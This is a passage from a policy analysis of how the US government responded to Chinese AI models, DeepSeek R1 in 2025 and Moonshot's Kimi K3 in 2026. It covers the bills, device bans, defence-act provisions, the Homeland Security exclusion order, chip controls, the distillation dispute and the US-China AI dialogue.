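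Under Hawley's bill, a company that broke the research rules could face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal contracts and grants, and the government could sue them for three times its losses. Deliberate breaches of the trade rules would carry the criminal penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which go up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also have made the research offence grounds for deporting non-citizens.

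The import ban in Hawley's bill, read literally, covers R1's weights, so downloading them would probably have become a crime. The research rule goes further and bars Americans from transferring research information "directly to or from" a Chinese company, so an engineer who downloaded DeepSeek's technical report from the company's website might have broken it. Trump and John Cornyn had both hoped that American companies would learn from DeepSeek's low-cost methods, but the bill could have made that illegal.

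Of all the measures in this period, Hawley's bill best fits the view that DeepSeek's progress alarmed American leaders. It combined tighter export controls, a ban on Chinese models and an end to joint research. "Ensuring American economic superiority means cutting China off from American ingenuity," Hawley said. But the bill would also have kept Americans from benefiting from Chinese advances. A leading country loses little that way when its rival is far behind, but it has much more to learn from a rival that has caught up.

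Hawley's staff seem to have written the bill in a hurry. One definition cites the wrong section, and "tensor processing unit", a kind of AI chip, is misspelled as "tenor processing unit". AGORA lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

### The bill modelled on the TikTok ban

Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act on 6 February and introduced it the next day. Sixteen other House members joined them, making twelve Democrats and six Republicans in all. *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) compares the plan to the existing policy on TikTok. Joe Biden signed the TikTok ban on federal devices in December 2022 (Nover, *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*).

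The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, gives the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring federal agencies to remove the DeepSeek app and any later app or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company. It makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. The bill sets no penalties and does not affect private users, chips or research.

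The two sponsors said the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, ABC News reported in *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. Gottheimer told Fortune that China had often tried to "capture data on Americans" through software and devices. He meant the bill as a first step while Congress investigated the app.

The sponsors also included John Moolenaar, who wanted tougher chip controls, and Haley Stevens, who wanted more money for research. Each could back the bill without giving up that aim, so the bill's broad support shows little about how its sponsors felt about China catching up.

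The Senate had a matching bill, which Congress Docket summarizes in *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The House version was still in the Oversight Committee in July 2026, according to the tracking site PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*. By then, other measures had achieved most of the bill's aims.

### Agencies and states acted first

Federal agencies control their own devices, so they could restrict DeepSeek without waiting for Congress. The Navy warned its personnel not to use it in the last week of January 2025. Within days, the Pentagon began blocking the service on its networks after some staff had used it at work. The House's administrative office also told congressional offices not to use it. NASA followed on 31 January, noting that DeepSeek's servers were outside the United States. The Commerce Department banned it from government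 devices in March. Although the department also runs export controls, this was an ordinary decision about its own equipment.

Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state devices by 18 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Oklahoma and Alabama joined them in March, bringing the total to at least five states in two months. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese AI models.

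The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) gave state employees and contractors until 12 February, the day after the governor issued it, to delete any DeepSeek app from government devices. It also barred everyone from using the apps on state-run wireless networks, even on their own phones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor cited security flaws that researchers had found, such as sending data without encryption, and the risk that Beijing might get users' data.

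South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers the same month over similar worries, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Neither Virginia nor South Korea had a lead in AI to defend, and neither did Italy when it blocked the app.

China's progress in AI still helped indirectly to cause the bans, even if the officials who imposed them didn't mind China catching up. R1 was good and cheap enough to make the app popular, and an app on millions of phones is a much bigger data risk than an obscure one.

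### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The House Select Committee on China published its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi summarized it in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Moolenaar called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". The evidence for the four main charges varies widely in quality.

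The charge about data is the best supported. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand it. The committee also reported technical links between DeepSeek and Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and China Mobile. But it accused DeepSeek of "covertly" passing Americans' data to the Communist Party. Storing data in China makes that possible but doesn't prove that it happens, and the storage wasn't covert, since DeepSeek had disclosed it.

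The committee claimed that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85 percent of its responses to suppress content on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. Most people ask a chatbot about other things, so the figure must describe only answers to politically sensitive questions, for which it's plausible.

The committee also accused DeepSeek of training its model on material "unlawfully obtained" from American models. There was little public evidence of deliberate distillation at the time, and breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily illegal.

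The committee worded its claim about chips most cautiously. DeepSeek "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by getting around export controls. SemiAnalysis's estimate was lower, at about 50,000, many of them legal to buy. The committee also blamed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes in the rules of October 2023. But a company that designs a chip to stay below a legal limit is obeying the rule, and if the chip is still too powerful, the limit is badly set. The committee sent Nvidia a letter demanding answers about its sales to China and Southeast Asia.

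Most of the recommendations concerned AI capability. The committee wanted Washington to widen export controls, enforce them better, deal with the risks from Chinese models and prepare for a strategic surprise in advanced AI. The charges about spying and censorship don't justify the chip controls, because restricting Nvidia's exports wouldn't keep Americans' chat records out of China. The case for those controls depended on the charges about chips and distillation, for which the evidence was weaker.

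### From all Chinese AI to DeepSeek alone

Two months later, lawmakers introduced a broader bill that would cover AI from any "foreign adversary", not only DeepSeek. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), dated 25 June 2025. Moolenaar backed a House version introduced the same day.

Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to list the AI that foreign adversaries produce, and the list would become public within 180 days. The council is a body of federal officials that judges whether a supplier endangers the government. Summaries of the House bill differ on what the listing would lead to. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* says agencies would have to "review and consider" excluding the listed products, while Digital Policy Alert's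 *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* describes a prohibition with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Moolenaar calls it a ban. Either way, it would apply only to the government's own use.

The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, and in October Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed". Krishnamoorthi had also tried an amendment in August 2025. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* has nearly the same opening text as the House bill and was apparently meant for the annual defence bill. Congress did add a provision on Chinese AI to the defence bill, but it was much narrower.

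The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) became law on 18 December 2025. It includes the intelligence authorization act for the same fiscal year, and each act has a provision on DeepSeek.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the provision that gave the defence secretary 30 days to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from the defence department's systems and devices. The ban also covers AI developed by companies that High-Flyer owns or funds, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department. The secretary can grant exceptions for research, testing, military operations and critical missions.

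For AI from other Chinese companies, the secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance within the same 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which makes it sound much stronger than it is.

Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies and is narrower still. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it applies only to "the DeepSeek application" and its successors on national security systems. The director of national intelligence had 60 days to write the rules for removing them. This rule is looser than the one for an army supply office, which seems odd, but a spy agency may have good reasons to study a Chinese model closely.

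Congress has used the defence bill this way before. The law firm Freshfields traces the approach to the 2019 act, which banned telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of the annual defence bill.

Kraus thinks the most significant step away from China in the 2026 act may be the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which has nothing to do with DeepSeek's app. It restricts American investment in AI, chips and high-performance computing with links to China and other "countries of concern". It authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, about nine times what the Treasury had asked for in early 2024.

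This is a real capability measure, and it resembles a milder version of the investment ban in Hawley's bill. But it isn't good evidence of a reaction to R1, because it builds on an executive order Biden signed in 2023. Treasury rules already required companies to report certain investments in Chinese AI and banned others. Congress gave those rules a firmer legal basis and more money. R1 may have won the measure some votes, but nobody can tell how many.

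### The Homeland Security order

Civilian agencies still had no common rule. On 20 October 2026 the government published an order from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, requiring them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice at length.

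Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act lets the government shut out a supplier in stages:

1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council as a possible security risk.
2. The council reviews public and secret information and recommends whether to exclude the supplier, remove its products, or both.
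3. One of three officials decides whether to issue an order. The homeland security secretary covers civilian agencies, the defence secretary covers the military and the director of national intelligence covers the intelligence agencies.

Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the procedure this way. Officials had hardly used it before. The first order, against Acronis, a backup software company headquartered in Switzerland, took effect in July 2025, but the government made it public only in September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The choice of Acronis as the first target shows that the power was not designed for an AI race.

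The DeepSeek order also stayed out of public view for months, and its date is unclear. Bot Mutiny says the order bears a release date of 24 July, and ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) also places it in late July. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

The order was probably not a reaction to a second Chinese model catching up, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July. Even if the July date for the order is correct, it came only eight days after that release, and the council had to review evidence and make a recommendation first. The order also applies to DeepSeek and its affiliates, not to Moonshot.

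Mullin's reasons were about data and the security of government systems. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices. Officials who type questions into its apps could hand Beijing "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. Mullin also cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app, and warned that the models might contain malware. Johnson points out that some of the privacy complaints would also apply to American AI models.

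The order goes further than the TikTok ban because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can find and delete the TikTok app, but R1's weights are public, so a software supplier can build R1 into its own product under another name and run it on American servers. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) called such products a major tracking challenge. An agency would probably have to ask each supplier which models it uses and trust the answers.

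Concern about malware is enough to explain a ban that covers the model's weights, though such a rule usually suggests fear that a rival is catching up. The Commerce Department's tests of R1 had shown that a downloaded model can be unsafe wherever it runs. A ban on government use also does little to slow DeepSeek down, whether it covers the weights or only the app, because the company loses almost nothing when an American agency stops using software it gives away.

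The order exempts national security systems and systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence. Other officials have authority over those systems, and the 2026 defence act had already dealt with DeepSeek on many of them, so the exemption is not a loophole.

Agencies could ask for exceptions if they had a "compelling justification", such as a critical task they could not otherwise perform. They had to ask within 60 days of the order. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. The notice does not specify how to count the days, and Johnson understood the rule to mean that agencies had to apply 60 days in advance.

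China's foreign ministry objected on the day of publication. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology, and would protect its companies' rights. This is the ministry's standard language, and she announced no retaliation. ABC News reports that Beijing had proposed its own limits on exporting some advanced AI models the previous week, so both governments were now restricting the spread of Chinese AI.

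### Chip controls went both ways

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted the sales, and in May it dropped Biden's diffusion rule. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume. In December, ten days before the defence act became law, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

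Kraus calls these chip sales "a notable exception" to the separation of the two countries' technology. They matter more than that to the question of catch-up, because export controls were Washington's strongest means of limiting China's AI capabilities. The administration abolished the diffusion rule that Elizabeth Warren and Hawley had wanted to strengthen, and it restricted the H20 for only about three months. By the end of the year, little remained of the "very strong" response Howard Lutnick had promised.

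American leaders sold China better chips eleven months after R1, which is hard to explain if they mainly feared that China would catch up. Calm could explain the sale, but competition explains it better. David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that definition a Chinese laboratory that depends on Nvidia is partly a victory. The government's share of the revenue also suggests that Trump saw the chips as something to bargain with. Many members of Congress, however, wanted the opposite policy.

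### Which measures responded to parity?

The table sorts the measures by what they would do, which is often different from what their supporters said about them.

| Measure | Stated reason | Aimed at | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's decoupling bill | Stop helping Chinese AI | Capability | Not enacted |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Surveillance, misinformation | Data | Not enacted |
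| Agency and state device bans, 2025 | Data access, security flaws | Data | In force |
| *DeepSeek Unmasked* | Spying, theft, evasion of chip rules | Both | Report and a letter to Nvidia |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Protect government from adversaries' AI | Data and system security | Not enacted |
| Defence act, sections 1532 and 6604 | National security | Data and system security | Law since December 2025 |
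| Outbound investment act | Keep American money out of sensitive technology | Capability | Law, based on a 2023 order |
| Chip controls | Slow Chinese AI | Capability | Tightened, then loosened |
| Homeland Security order | Data access, possible malware | Data and system security | In force since mid-2026 |

The measures that name DeepSeek and took effect all apply to the government's own devices and systems. The only capability measure Congress passed began before R1, and the administration reversed much of its own chip policy. Hawley's bill, which came closest to a direct response to parity, failed.

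Stated reasons aren't fully reliable evidence of motive, especially for the Homeland Security order. The 2018 act allows the government to exclude suppliers that endanger its supply chain, but not suppliers that have simply become too good, so Mullin would have had to write about data and malware even if his real worry had been that China was catching up. Some supporters may have mixed the two concerns. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar praised the order and in the same statement accused DeepSeek of getting around the controls on chips "that keep America ahead of the CCP".

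The scope of a rule is harder to disguise than its purpose. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale. That complaint was about capability, but Mullin's order did not cite it, and of the six companies it excluded only DeepSeek. Congress had made the same choice in the defence act, which required action on DeepSeek but only asked the Pentagon to consider the rest. A government that wanted to hold back China's best models would have had little reason to single out DeepSeek, the most famous of them.

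Federal law also did not restrict the private market, so it did not address Jay Obernolte and Brian Babin's fear that Chinese open-weight models might become the foundation of the world's AI. In October 2026, an American company could still download DeepSeek's latest model and build a product on it, as long as it didn't sell that product to the government. Two House committee chairs addressed that gap in a report the following month. By then, they were also worried about another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

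## The repeat case: Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the talks with China that followed

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models Americans could buy. David Sacks called it "concerning" the next day. Within a week Trump, who had called DeepSeek's cheap method a positive in 2025, was threatening to block Chinese models. Yet in September 2026 his government agreed with China to hold regular talks on AI.

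K3 did not start the talks, which dated from May, or the accusations behind the threats, which dated from April. The threats do look like alarm at a rival catching up, and the talks look a little like the calm that parity is supposed to bring.

### How close K3 came

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge into one index. K3 scored 57 and came third, Taboga reports, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That put it about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. It also beat both leading American models in blind comparisons of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see.

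K3 was cheaper than its closest rivals, but by a much smaller margin than R1. It cost $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5, but it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running the whole index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. With Elon Musk's Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker American model, it cost $640. K3 was also slower than all three. Alvin Graylin, who had called the race unwinnable in 2025, said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Chinese companies charged a tenth of American prices, which is a large exaggeration in K3's case.

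Moonshot didn't claim very cheap training either. Trump had welcomed R1 mostly because of lower costs, and K3 gave him much less reason to be pleased on that score. Reactions to K3 should therefore be better evidence than reactions to R1 of how leaders feel when China catches up.

K3 also undercut estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, such as CAISI's for DeepSeek in April. American officials and executives "took comfort" in those estimates, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article's title goes too far, since K3 trailed two models already on sale and the companies behind them were working on stronger ones. The Commerce Department maintained that America still led. But the lead was only a few weeks or months, shorter than Washington had been counting on, and anyone would soon be able to download K3.

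### Threats in the first two weeks

Sacks had given up the title of AI czar by then, but he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he concluded. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that Anthropic had proposed letting the government block unsafe models five weeks earlier, and that Sacks had recommended light regulation for years.

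His mood had changed more than his advice. In August 2025 he was pleased that companies kept overtaking one another, but now he was worried because one of those companies was Chinese. He asked for nothing that would slow Moonshot down, so this is still the competitive reading. He also told Axios that he believed America would win if it kept to Trump's policies.

Others also connected K3 to their own concerns. TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose”* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for scaring away talent, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate why American companies were spending about eight times as much as Chinese ones.

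The following week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could impose sanctions over stolen intellectual property, and by 23 July Trump was threatening to cut off American access to Chinese models, according to DW. Both threats were signs of alarm, and they came from the two men who would later negotiate with Beijing. A ban on the models would have gone much further than anything Trump supported after R1.

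A ban would also have been hard to enforce once Moonshot published K3's weights, which it planned to do on 27 July. It would have bound law-abiding American companies while their foreign competitors kept using the model.

Many of those American companies objected. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, said on 27 July that the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, and that Silicon Valley was "overwhelmingly pushing back". Nearly 200 start-ups appealed to the government not to cut off their access to Chinese models, because they thought losing it would make American companies less competitive. Companies also had money at stake, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, had been publicly promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to Slashdot.

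Trump's threat did not lead to a general ban. By early September, Congress was advancing a milder bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Homeland Security order, which may date from eight days after K3's release, covered DeepSeek but not Moonshot.

### The distillation dispute

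The threats of sanctions were based on the charge of distillation, which OpenAI had made against DeepSeek in January 2025. In April 2026 the White House officially accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale". MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns* reports that two House committee chairs opened an investigation into Chinese models a week later. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other laboratories of collecting millions of exchanges with its models.

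China's Ministry of Commerce answered after American officials threatened sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it Beijing's first direct response to the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build K3. The ministry said that:

- the accusation had no evidence or legal basis behind it;
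- Chinese models had come out so soon after American ones that copying could not explain them;
- many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves;
- American start-ups and some large multinationals opposed the sanctions.

It promised to take "all measures necessary" if Washington acted, and in the same statement asked for more dialogue on AI.

The ministry's point about timing is its most interesting, but it is only partly convincing, because a company can distil an older American model for months and finish its own soon after a new American one appears. The complaint about American distillation is hard to judge because the ministry named no companies. It is also awkward to combine with the denial, since the ministry defended distillation as normal while saying that Chinese companies had not relied on it.

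Independent analysts mostly thought distillation had helped but could not be the whole explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called it a real problem that the government should help address. But in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) argued that the narrower the gap became, the harder it was to believe that Chinese laboratories kept up "on distillation alone". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another think tank, credited talent, infrastructure and resources for much of K3's success. She also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, since a distilled model may be less capable than its scores suggest. If she's right, K3 may have been somewhat further behind than it looked.

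Three American security agencies backed the charge in an advisory of 8 September against six Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee identifies the agencies as the NSA, which handles electronic spying, the FBI, and CISA, which defends civilian networks. Sources still disagreed about how much distillation explained the narrower gap. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that one American official described it as Washington's main explanation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

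The answer matters for policy much as the argument over DeepSeek's chips did. If China caught up by copying, stopping the copying should restore the American lead and restrictions are worthwhile, but if it caught up mainly through its own engineers, restrictions will achieve less than hoped. As with DeepSeek, an official who believed the charge of copying could be angry and still fairly confident about the race.

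### The House report and the fear of dependence

The House investigation ended on 20 November with a 50-page report by Republicans Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar of the China committee. They had announced the investigation on 29 April, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

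The chairmen reached five findings. American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of the use was hard to trace. Companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open model matched them on price and performance. Much of China's apparent progress came from American models. Beijing was giving models away to make other countries dependent. The risks were growing because the models were becoming more capable and could behave in ways that ordinary testing might miss.

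IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the committees learned from three companies:

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, which delivers food, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
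- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public found out only when an independent developer recognized it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not show this use. The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk to customers' data, which sets their report apart from the device bans of 2025. They worried about the weights, what the models could do and who would control the next version.

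They compared Chinese AI to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The evidence from the three companies only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model, which it had built into a larger system, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences required large users to negotiate terms. Those changes would hurt a company that needed the newest version, but a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever the developer does later.

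The chairmen's case on hacking is stronger. In September an American AI company reported that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks on software by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Chan had guessed in July that a Chinese model at the level of Mythos might be "around the corner", and in hacking one appeared about two months later.

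This is the clearest case in either episode of the size of the gap itself alarming American politicians. In 2025, Jay Obernolte took some comfort from the idea that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. Garbarino and Moolenaar also believed there had been copying, but this didn't reassure them.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations were more moderate than their language. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers find cases like Composer 2. They also wanted the government to test Chinese models systematically and to launch an American open-weight initiative. Someone with the competitive reading would want that initiative too. The chairmen did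 not ask for the general ban that Trump had threatened in July, perhaps because so many American companies would have fought it, for reasons their own report explained.

### Why Washington talked to Beijing

The two governments were also talking during this dispute. At a summit in Beijing in May, they discussed a protocol of best practices for powerful AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same agreement in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

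The two governments announced the dialogue in nearly identical words but gave it different names. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new term for all AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Some likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

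Bessent led for the American side, and he gave his reasons several times.

| Date in 2026 | What Bessent said |
|---|---|
| 14 May | The talks were possible "because we are in the lead"; their purpose was to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| June | China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" in AI |
| 16 September | America "remains the leader" and was open to discussing "shared risks" |
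| 10 November | The dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" |

The first statement comes from the CNBC interview *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), the second from Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026), the third from Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026), and the last from The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Across the four statements, Bessent described an American lead as the condition for the talks and addressing dangers to both countries as their purpose. He did not say in any of them that America should talk because China had caught up.

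Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports Bessent's claim that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. That is nearly the reverse of Goldstein and Salib's argument that parity should bring the two sides together. In the invented numbers used earlier to illustrate their argument, a country with only a 5 percent chance of winning expects −185 from racing and should be eager for a truce. Bessent's claim fits a rival in that position, but it doesn't explain why Washington wanted to discuss guardrails.

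The shared danger explains that better. Mythos had exposed serious software flaws that spring, and banks were making urgent repairs. A criminal with such a model could attack either country, regardless of which was ahead in AI. In the autumn, someone used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks, according to public reports that the House chairmen cite.

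The formal models of restraint also depend on a shared danger, but they predict that rivals who fear it will slow down, and neither government had agreed to do that. The Trump administration flatly rejected calls from AI companies to pace development, citing the race with China. China's foreign ministry objected to the same calls and warned of "fear-mongering". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Agreeing to an incident channel requires a leader to give up almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how much Trump still valued being first.

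Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, four months after K3 came out. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America could not find that in any written statement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). If Trump meant what he said about guardrails, his position had moved some way since September.

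China's progress may still have influenced the talks even if American officials didn't say so, because negotiators have little reason to tell the other side that it has caught up. Berkowitz read the September agreement as an acknowledgement that the Chinese were serious competition. If Bessent had believed that talks required a clear American lead, K3 should have made him more hesitant, yet the talks went ahead. He may have thought that the lead had survived, or he may have made the claim for voters at home. But the talks began in May, when his own government thought DeepSeek was eight months behind, so China did not have to catch up for them to start.

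### R1 and K3 side by side

| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | About level with o1; OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3 | About level with Opus 4.8, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cost claim | Under $6 million to train V3; about 1/27 of o1's price | No claim of cheap training; 29–57% cheaper to test than the nearest American models |
| Official tone | Trump mostly welcoming, Sacks confident, Lutnick and many in Congress alarmed | Sacks worried, Trump and Bessent threatening, House chairmen alarmed |
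| Measures taken | Device bans, then two provisions in the defence act; chip controls tightened and later loosened | Security advisory and House report; private companies still using Chinese models in November |
| Negotiation | Nobody prominent proposed AI talks because of R1 | Dialogue and incident channel, growing out of talks that began in May |

The most striking difference is Trump's change of tone. He described R1 as a "positive" but treated K3 as something to keep out of the country. K3 did not bore him, as it might have if he had become used to parity. Nvidia's shares fell far less after K3 than after R1, so the reaction did not depend on a large crash.

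These two cases can't show that Washington grows more alarmed each time China catches up, because China caught up in both and they differ only in other ways. To find out what effect catching up has, we would need to compare them with a similar moment when China had not caught up.

Much else had changed in the eighteen months since R1. Models had become much better at hacking, so the same gap between American and Chinese models could worry an official more in 2026 than in 2025. The White House had already accused China of theft. American companies had come to rely on Chinese models, which gave Congress a new fear and start-ups a reason to resist a ban. Washington was also fighting over whether to regulate AI, and either side could cite K3 in its favor. Trump was planning four meetings with Xi in one year, with tariffs, farm purchases and coal on the agenda. Rival governments that meet that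 often will probably discuss AI whatever the state of the technology.

April 2026 is the closest available comparison to a period without a shock like R1's or K3's. DeepSeek had released a new model, but American testers placed it eight months behind. The White House still made its distillation charge that month, and the House opened its investigation. So officials could become alarmed about Chinese AI without believing that China had caught up. K3 seems to have led to stronger threats, since talk of sanctions and a ban came within days of its release. But that is a guess from timing, and Bessent had already called China's getting ahead the biggest risk three weeks before K3 came out.
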